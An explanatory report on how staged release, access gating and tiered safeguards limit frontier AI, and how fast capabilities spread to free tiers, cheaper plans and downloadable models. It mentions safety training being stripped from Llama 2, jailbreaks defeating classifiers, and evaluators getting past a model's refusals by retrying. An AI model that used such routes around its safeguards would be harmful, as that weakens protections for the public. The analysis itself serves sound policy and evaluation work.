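# How fast frontier AI capabilities reach free and cheap services, and whether staged access can still control risk

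## What are staged release, access gating and tiered safeguards?

Staged release, access gating and tiered safeguards are ways AI developers limit what people can do with a powerful model. Developers use them when the same ability can both help and harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software is as useful to people who want to break into the software as it is to those who repair it.

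All of these methods depend on whether people can get a similar model elsewhere, which the developer does not control. Often they soon can, sometimes within months, through a rival's free service or as a download. The restriction then still inconveniences honest users, while anyone set on misuse uses the other model. How useful the restriction remains depends on how long it takes for a similar model to become available elsewhere, and on what the developer wanted the restriction to achieve.

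### Closed models, open weights and free tiers

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. If the developer keeps that file on its own servers, the model is closed. People then use it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests, and they receive only its answers. An open-weight model is one whose file the developer publishes, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. "Open source" strictly means more than this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. These omissions hardly matter for misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

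Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that the host of a closed model can still monitor and cap its use after launch, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone with the old one can keep using it or retrain it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Licence terms are a weak substitute for the host's controls. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

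Both closed and open-weight models can be free. Companies that sell closed models often run a free tier, usually with a cap on use or a weaker model. Free-tier users are still on the company's servers, so the company can log their activity and block or ban them. Open-weight models cost nothing to download, but Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that ordinary personal computers are unlikely to run the large ones, so users need better hardware. A free chatbot can therefore give millions of people a capability under some supervision, while a download probably reaches fewer people but comes with no supervision.

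### When, who and what

Suppose a company has trained a model that can find a flaw in a web server and write the code to exploit it.

Under staged release, a company might give a model to fifty security firms in March, to paying customers in June and to everyone in September. Before each step, it decides whether what it has learned so far justifies going ahead. By September everyone has the same access, and the groups differ only in when they got it.

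Under access gating, the company lets only applicants who meet a condition use the model, such as proving who they are (banks call this a know-your-customer check) or showing that they work in security. The company refuses everyone else, no matter how long the model has been out.

Under tiered safeguards, the florist and the security engineer both get the model on the first day, but the engineer can do more with it. If the florist asks for working attack code, a classifier (a separate automated system that screens requests and answers) blocks the reply. The engineer gets the code because the company has vetted them. A scheme that unlocks blocked abilities for vetted people is called a trusted access programme.

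Developers combine these three measures freely. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to cyber defenders in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the version opened to the public that June was the same underlying model with different safeguards. It still helps to distinguish the measures because they fail in different ways. Staged release doesn't help if nobody uses the extra time. Access gating fails when an impostor passes the check or an approved user shares a login. Tiered safeguards fail when someone uses a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the blocks.

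### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The first well-known staged release of a language model was OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed abuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam, so OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI recast its decision to withhold the model as a "staged release" three months later, in May.

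| Date (2019) | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first tool for detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on social impacts, a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A stronger detection tool, an updated report |

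*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI staged the release because text quality tends to rise with a model's size, so each small version could serve as a trial for the next larger one. OpenAI also gated access during the staged release, sharing the larger versions with four research institutions before releasing them to the public. Its standard contract barred a partner from passing the model on or using it commercially, and required the partner to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

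OpenAI used its partners' results in its release decisions. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI treated the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by retraining GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and white supremacy. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was attempting such misuse, but it was mostly watching public forums. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) objected that this monitoring would miss private plans and skilled, well-funded groups, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged a similar limitation for state-backed hackers.

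Meanwhile, outsiders were replicating GPT-2. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that some researchers could do this, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had succeeded. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, put a full-size model online before the last stage of OpenAI's release.

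*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the two students adapted the code of Grover, a similar text generator from another laboratory, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Neither student had worked on language models before. The training run used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most test sets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. The dataset stayed in use longer than the model, with roughly 1.2 million downloads in February 2023 alone, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Gokaslan says the substitute became the standard because OpenAI never released the original dataset.

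OpenAI published the full model in November anyway. It acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it wanted to give the field a complete test case. The policy had kept a model of this size out of public hands for between six and nine months, until two students released one.

It is harder to judge whether the time did any good. Critics called the staged release a publicity stunt. It produced research on detection, bias and persuasion, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, credits the testing with exposing some, though far from all, of GPT-2's capabilities and limitations. But the case provides little evidence on whether staging prevents harm, since there was hardly any harm to prevent, as far as anyone could see.

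### From publishing files to hosting tools

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-3, differently in 2020, keeping the weights private and letting approved customers use the model through an API. It reviewed each customer's application before launch and could end access afterwards.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement and gave a theory of it. A model is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use. Publishing the model file gives people both, while hosting the model lets them use the tool without getting the file.

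Shevlane doubted that developers could achieve much by choosing which information to publish, because any disclosure sufficient for the good uses would also be sufficient for the bad ones. The example is Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT, whose makers worried about offensive output and released the model without the last piece of code it needs to produce text. People who found replacement code online could use the model fully, and everyone else could not use it at all. GPT-2's release was not structured access by this standard, because the smaller versions were worse at all tasks, including harmless ones, and OpenAI had no control over any version once it was out.

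Structured access needs both use controls and controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls determine who may do what with the model. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged a middle group case by case. Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from getting around those rules by altering the model or building their own version of it. People can build their own version through distillation, training a new model on the old one's answers. A host can make distillation harder by limiting the number of queries, but it still has to answer some users' queries.

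Solaiman, who had been the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later arranged the options as a gradient with six levels:

- fully closed, with no outside access at all
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, typically a simple website or chat window
- API access, which can allow more, such as supervised retraining
- downloadable weights
- fully open, with the training data and code as well

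As release becomes more open, outside research and auditing get easier but control gets harder. Developers can also choose between gated and public access at the hosted, API or download level. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloads because an approved user can send the file to someone else. Staged release has a similar weakness when it is meant to end in a download. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

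Staged release doesn't quite fit on this scale because it moves a model from one point to another. GPT-2, for example, ended up available to download. Solaiman found, however, that after GPT-2 developers more often limited access to their language models, and the large companies kept the most powerful ones closed.

These measures leave a lot of power with the developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warns that a company that picks its own early users risks accusations of favouritism, and proposes that a neutral board choose them instead. Toh and Jain propose that public regulators decide which classes of user may have which classes of model. So far the rules mostly leave the choice to companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does list phased access, starting with registered API users, as an example of a safety measure, according to a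 summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

### Caution or commerce

Companies admit customers slowly both when they are short of computing power and when they are worried about misuse, so outsiders cannot tell the reason from the waiting list.

GPT-3 is an example of restricted access with mixed motives. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The revenue would pay for its research, the models were too expensive for most organisations to run themselves, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. Only the last reason is about safety. In September 2020, after receiving tens of thousands of applications for access, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. The restriction would have made business sense without the safety reason, though that does not make the safety reason false.

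High prices are ambiguous in the same way. They keep out casual users, and they do little to stop a well-funded attacker.

Some signs help distinguish a release staged for safety from one delayed for commercial reasons. A developer that stages for safety should be able to name, in advance, a finding that would stop the rollout. It should also give access first to people who can repair the damage, whether or not they are the best customers. GPT-2's release meets these criteria fairly well. OpenAI said in August 2019 that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, and it was giving the model away. The distinction matters most for when a restriction ends. A commercial delay can still give defenders time, but it ends when the chips arrive or the price falls, even if the defenders haven't finished.

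### Prevent, delay, or see

Developers tend to say that restrictions make a release "safer", which runs together three different aims.

The most ambitious goal is to prevent misuse by keeping a capability from everyone who would do harm with it. This requires both effective safeguards and the absence of any comparable model without them. A single open-weight release of such a model, anywhere, breaks the second condition. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and published a small version, motivated people could reproduce the larger ones, so secrecy was no longer workable.

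A more modest aim is to delay misuse. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, assumed that today's frontier capabilities will eventually spread widely. It argued that a developer can still warn the operators of critical infrastructure and limit access for a while to give them time to prepare. The model for this is responsible disclosure in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps quiet until the software's maker has had a chance to fix it. Restricting access for this purpose can still be useful when a rival is close behind. The rival's speed determines the length of the preparation window, the time defenders have before the capability is available without comparable safeguards. A few months may be plenty of time to patch a browser but far too little to replace a power grid's control systems.

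The remaining aim is to make misusers visible, since a company that hosts its model can see what people ask of it. In the same comment, OpenAI described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and noted that the hackers could have run published weights on their own machines without using OpenAI's systems. Hosting also lets a developer correct its guesses about misuse. After about two years of running its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. Once a free rival appears, the developer can still observe misusers who stay because the hosted model is better or more convenient, and some will. However, the misusers a developer would most want to watch are the most careful ones, and they are probably the ones who leave.

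## How quickly do frontier capabilities reach free and cheap services?

OpenAI took 14 months to bring GPT-4's level of performance from its $20-a-month plan to its free tier. In 2026, it began adding a GPT-6 model to the free tier five weeks after launching the first GPT-6 model to paying customers. The delay has shrunk, but by less than the difference between 14 months and five weeks, because the free GPT-6 model is smaller and free users still can't use the one that launched first.

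Restrictions weaken mostly because a rival offers something comparable or prices fall. A company's own free tier also matters, partly because so many people use it (OpenAI reports a billion weekly ChatGPT users) and partly because it competes with every other company's restricted model.

### Release dates since 2023

For the 2026 cases, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and Anthropic's announcements supply many of the dates.

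| Delay | Capability | First offered | Offered free or more cheaply | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To own free tier | GPT-4 | March 2023, $20 plan | May 2024, as GPT-4o, with limits | 14 months |
| To own free tier | Deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing long reports from web sources | February 2025, $200 plan | April 2025, in a lighter version | Under 3 months |
| To own free tier | GPT-5 | August 2025 | At launch, with limits | None |
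| To own free tier | GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Early August, smallest model only | 4 weeks |
| To own free tier | GPT-6 | 3 September 2026 | 8 October, smaller model only | 5 weeks |
| To own free tier | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Not by early December | Nearly 6 months so far |
| To a cheaper plan | Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents | 29 September 2026, $100 plan | 2 December, $20 plan | 9 weeks |
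| To a rival | o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model | September 2024, paid plans | January 2025, DeepSeek's free R1 chat | 4 months |
| To a rival | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary paid plans | 1 month |
| To a lower price | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 9 June, Fable 5 at under half the price | 2 months |
| To a lower price | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price | 26 days |

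The 14 months for GPT-4 measure only how long OpenAI took to offer the model for free itself. People could already use GPT-4 for free in March 2023 through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had run on it from the start.

In the recent cases, the end point also depends on which model is timed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced three models on 26 June: Sol (the flagship), Terra (mid-range) and Luna (the cheapest). All three opened to ChatGPT users on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026), and Luna became the free default in August, which gives the four weeks in the table. But free users still didn't have Sol in early December, five months on. Similarly, Founderz's *ChatGPT-6 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the launch of Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, to 3 September on paid plans, while free users got GPT-6 Luna.

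Measuring how long rivals took to catch up requires judging when two models are comparable. This is easier for DeepSeek's R1, which was a reasoning model like o1-preview (one that works through a problem at length before answering) and scored at a similar level in mathematics and coding. For Fable 5, the table relies on Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, who called GPT-5.6 Sol "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model". The rival took three months instead of one if we count from Mythos Preview in April.

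Sol and Fable 5 both came with safeguards, though. OpenAI said it had strengthened Sol's protections against sensitive cyber requests before release. A rival's hosted model undoes a restriction only to the extent that it blocks less, so a one-month lag in general ability doesn't necessarily mean a one-month lag in dangerous ability. Open-weight models, which trail by a few months, are the more serious problem here.

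Most of these cases come from a single company, and they are famous ones. They are good evidence that the delay can now be a matter of weeks, but weaker evidence of how long it typically is.

### What free users actually get

A company can ration a free service by limiting the number of messages, serving a smaller model, or reducing the model's reasoning time. OpenAI has used all three, and the mix has changed a lot since 2025.

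When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, free users got limited access to it. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* lists 10 messages every 5 hours, after which a smaller model took over, plus one message a day with the slower "Thinking" version. Subscribers on the $20 Plus plan got 80 messages every 3 hours, about 13 times as many per hour.

The gap was much wider for difficult questions. Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026), a guide on a company blog, reports that in March 2026 the free tier allowed one Thinking message a day and Plus allowed 3,000 a week, more than 400 times as many. Free users could try the frontier model on a problem, but they couldn't use it for a full day's work.

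In August 2026 OpenAI switched to rationing access mainly by model. Its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promised free users unlimited text chats with Luna and a Think button for harder questions, while paying users got Sol. On an internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. The free model was therefore nearly as good as the paid one for everyday factual questions. The test is weak evidence about long technical tasks, where one would expect the larger model to have a bigger advantage.

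| | Free ChatGPT, August 2025 | Free ChatGPT, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat model | GPT-5, the same as paying users | Luna, a smaller model than paying users get |
| Text messages | 10 every 5 hours, then a smaller model | Unlimited, subject to checks for abuse |
| Longer reasoning | One message a day | A Think button, using Luna |

Free users still face separate caps on file uploads, data analysis and images, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* explains. It isn't entirely clear which Luna model they have. According to the release notes, GPT-6 Luna began reaching free accounts on 8 October, but the FAQ still named GPT-5.6 Luna in early December. Either OpenAI hadn't updated the FAQ or the rollout was incomplete.

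ChatGPT's free tier also includes limited use of deep research and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026). Free users got a stronger model in Codex than in chat. At the end of October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed their Codex model as GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI had introduced as competitive with GPT-5.5, its previous flagship series. Codex is probably the more relevant part of the free tier for someone looking for software flaws.

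Smaller models aren't necessarily harmless, either. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Luna "High" for risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one step below its top rating, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language report *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*. GPT-5.6 Luna already had the same rating. Since August, then, OpenAI has offered free, unlimited chat with a model it places in a high-risk category, relying on safeguards to make that acceptable. At least for OpenAI, the free tier's lag behind the frontier is no longer large enough to serve as a safety measure by itself.

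Anthropic gives free users smaller models too. Engadget's *Claude AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 they could use Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 but not the flagship. On 30 June Anthropic made the new Sonnet 5 their default. claudefa.st's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a third-party guide, reports that the model scored 63.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had described three weeks earlier as its most capable model after Fable 5, scored 69.2%. Sonnet 5 is cheaper and gave free users, who never had access to Opus, most of Opus 4.8's measured programming ability.

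Perhaps the usual way for a capability to become free is that the company's next small model comes close to its flagship, which it keeps selling. Anyone who tracks capabilities by product name will therefore think the free tier is further behind than it is.

A product can reach a cheaper plan under the same name but rely less on the frontier model it launched with. Dots are OpenAI agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases for a user. They launched on 29 September, running on GPT-6 Astra, for subscribers paying at least $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI had already begun sending some tasks to cheaper models when Dots reached the $20 plan on 2 December. Subscribers on that plan therefore got the service, but not necessarily as much use of Astra as the first subscribers had.

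OpenAI told reporters it had used the two months to make dots more reliable with the help of eager early users. The release was staged, but its purpose was to test the product. OpenAI also faced competition from rivals including Meta's popular Muse assistant and a similar agent from the startup Instinct, and it needed to lower its costs. The head of ChatGPT's consumer business had said in November that dots were "compute-heavy" and that offering them widely would take a breakthrough in efficiency.

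### Fable 5 and the cost of computing

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of cost limiting access. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 as a model it had made safe for general use, and anyone could buy access through the API that day. Access was less stable over the summer for subscribers to Claude's monthly plans.

| Date (2026) | What Anthropic offered subscribers |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Fable 5 at no extra cost on the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans until 22 June, then payment by use |
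| 12 June | No access for anyone, after the US government imposed export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 again, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit, until 7 July |
| 8 July | An extension to 12 July |
| 12 July | A further extension to 19 July |
| 20 July | Fable 5 as a lasting part of Max and premium Team seats, for up to half of the weekly limit. Pro and standard Team seats pay by use |

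The June suspension was for security reasons, but the other changes concerned capacity. At launch, Anthropic said it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict, and that it would restore Fable 5 to the plans permanently once it had enough computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the July return, again included the model in the plans for a short period, followed by charges based on use.

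The safeguards can't explain where Anthropic drew the line between plans. A Pro subscriber who pays by use gets Fable 5 just as a Max subscriber does. If Anthropic had thought Pro subscribers too risky, selling them the model by the token would have made no sense. (A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers usually charge per million of them.)

Cost is a barrier for ordinary users. Anthropic gave Pro subscribers a one-time $100 credit when their included access ended. At the API price of $50 per million output tokens, that buys 2 million output tokens, or fewer once the user has paid for input. The credit might last months for someone who asks occasional questions, but an agent working on a large program could use it up quickly.

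A well-funded attacker can pay for access, so for assessing misuse, Fable 5 became publicly available on 9 June. It hadn't reached the free tier by December, but that mostly affected how many casual users had it. Counting only free services would date its spread far too late.

Competition also seems to have changed the terms. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argued that GPT-5.6 Sol had made Anthropic's original plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. The timing mostly fits. GPT-5.6 opened to the public on 9 July, Anthropic extended access again three days later, and by 18 July it had announced that Max subscribers would keep Fable 5. But the first extension came before that release, and Sharma (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*, linked it to complaints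 from users. OpenAI's preview of Sol was already public by then, so competition and complaints may both have contributed.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* applies the same terms to the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and still excludes the free plan.

Access can also shrink after a launch. Elon Musk's company xAI introduced an always-on agent called Grok Bot in August 2026, and by early November the company appeared to have tightened the weekly usage limit. *Elon Musk Needs to Save Money on Grok* (Wright, 2026) quotes Musk's explanation that the cost of serving the agent was "unsustainably high relative to revenue".

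Whether a cheap plan includes a capability can change with computing costs and competitors' prices. If a developer relies on high running costs to keep a dangerous model out of most people's hands, that barrier will probably last only months.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

The standard method for measuring how fast a capability gets cheaper is to fix a score on a benchmark (a standard test), find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and compare those models' prices. List prices for the newest models are a poor guide because each new flagship can do more than the last.

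The price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on the MMLU test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPT-3.5 scored 64.8%. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small Google model, reached that score at the lower price.

The price of achieving the same score fell by a factor of about 286 (20 ÷ 0.07) in 23 months, or an average factor of about 19 per year (286^(12/23)).

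That is one score on one test, and an easy one by 2024. A 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI did the same for six benchmarks and several levels of performance, fitting a trend to the price of the cheapest model that reached each level. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

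This range is too wide to forecast the price of a specific capability, such as hacking, from a single rate of decline. Even at the slowest rate, a 9-fold drop each year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $111 in a year and $12 in two.

Developers' own claims in 2026 suggest the same trend over much shorter periods. OpenAI said in June that GPT-5.6 Terra performed competitively with GPT-5.5 at half the price. In September, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, it described GPT-6.1 Sol as offering "near-Astra intelligence" for coding, computer use and professional work at one-fifth of Astra's token prices. "Near" allows for a gap that might matter on the hardest tasks, including those most relevant to misuse.

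Anthropic's highest prices have come down too. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half what Mythos Preview had cost two months earlier. Anthropic said that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted and costs the same, was comparable to or somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview in most cases, so the comparison comes close to holding performance fixed.

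The next price cut was smaller. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1's $10 and $50. The newer model also scores higher on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming tasks, with 49.1% against 32.4%. A buyer who needed only the older model's score would therefore save at least a fifth for the same number of tokens, and more if a cheaper model also reaches that score.

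Token prices can mislead when models differ in how much they write. A model with half the price per token costs more for the same job if it needs three times as many tokens. For agents, which may work for hours, the cost of a finished task is a better measure. OpenAI uses such a measure in LifeVal, its test of everyday tasks such as booking classes and ordering groceries. It told reporters that GPT-6.2 Sol cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder tasks, but that ratio doesn't show whether Sol completes as many of them. OpenAI also says its GPT-6.2 models need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, Forlini reports.

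The price of a service can also differ from what it costs to run. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cites. Some of the apparent fall in cost, particularly on free tiers, may reflect subsidies from investors, and a company that runs short of their money could bring back the old message caps.

Companies may also have less spare computing power to give away. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarised an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The estimate is informal, and its figures for capacity and demand are hard to compare directly. If it is roughly right, companies will probably keep rationing their newest and most expensive models, as Anthropic has with Fable. Last year's level of performance can still get cheaper,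 because smaller models keep reaching it.

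## How far behind the frontier are models anyone can download?

The best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. Most estimates from 2026 fall in that range, both for general ability and for hacking, the dangerous capability that evaluators have studied most closely. Models small enough for a home computer are further behind, perhaps by as much as a year.

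The lag between frontier models and those anyone can download roughly determines how much time defenders have to prepare. Estimates of it are imprecise because they depend on the test, the rule for counting the lag, and how hard the evaluator tried to get good results from each model.

### How to measure a lag

An evaluator takes an open-weight model's score, finds when a closed model first scored that high, and counts the months between the two releases.

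Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number.

| Model | Type | Released | Index score | Uncertainty range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 |
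| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1 to 165.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Kimi K2.6 is five months behind the frontier, measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score at least as high. The lag is more than eight months if we count from GPT-5, the last frontier model that Kimi K2.6 beat.

Kimi K2.6's score is too uncertain to give a precise lag. At the bottom of its uncertainty range, the model would score below GPT-5 and lag by over eight months. At the top, it would beat GPT-5.4 Pro, the highest-scoring closed model at the time, and have no lag.

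Reading the ranges separately exaggerates the problem, though. All four extend about 3 points below the model's score and 8 above it, which suggests that the models share much of the error. If Kimi K2.6's score is too low, GPT-5.4 Pro's probably is too. Epoch therefore resamples its benchmark scores many times, recalculating the index and comparing the two models each time. It counts the open model as having caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

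Epoch applied this rule to the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and the lag averaged four months. The 5% threshold favors open models. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the average would have been six months.

The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, 8 points takes about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). So four months is probably a low estimate of the general lag, and six or seven months seems a more central estimate.

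Epoch AI had published a similar estimate in October 2025. It found an average lag of three months and about 7 points, over a much longer period that began in January 2023.

All of these figures measure the age of the frontier that open models have already matched. They don't show how long the current closed models will stay ahead, which a company deciding on a restriction would want to know. If the latest jump in frontier capability was unusually large, open models could take longer to match it.

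### Models that run on one graphics card

GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters. Even at one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run smaller models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B came out in July 2025 and scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months before.

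Epoch warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also over a year old and based on question-answering tests and people's ratings of chatbots, so it is weak evidence about whether a home computer can run a capable hacking agent.

### The UK study of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a more direct measurement in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

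AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, which tested skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with three to ten years of experience, and 8 required experts. Each model had five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens.

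GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

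The lag was longer here. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had never been at the frontier for hacking.

AISI used the two sets of results to estimate that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. DeepSeek was more than 7 months behind on the network attack. AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

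AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that reached a given step there might not reach it against a well-defended company.

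In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested that open-weight models may lag further on long tasks because they sometimes generalise less well than closed ones, even if they look strong on the surface. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in that conclusion, but the suggestion fits the pattern in AISI's results.

The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' listed prices:

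| Model | 100-million-token network run | Per narrow task that both models in the pair always solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts partly make up for using a weaker model when a single success is enough, but they don't help if every run gets stuck at the same step.

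Safeguards were only a minor obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

### US tests and the arrival of Kimi K3

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart in the US government, tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6 and its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The lag was therefore about four months for hacking and six months overall.

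CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam design. It jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability, so evaluators can compare models that weren't all tested on the same tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

The gap varies much more across individual tests than the averages suggest. On GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9%. On ExploitBench, a public test in which models write attacks for 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. An evaluator who looked only at science questions would see almost no lag.

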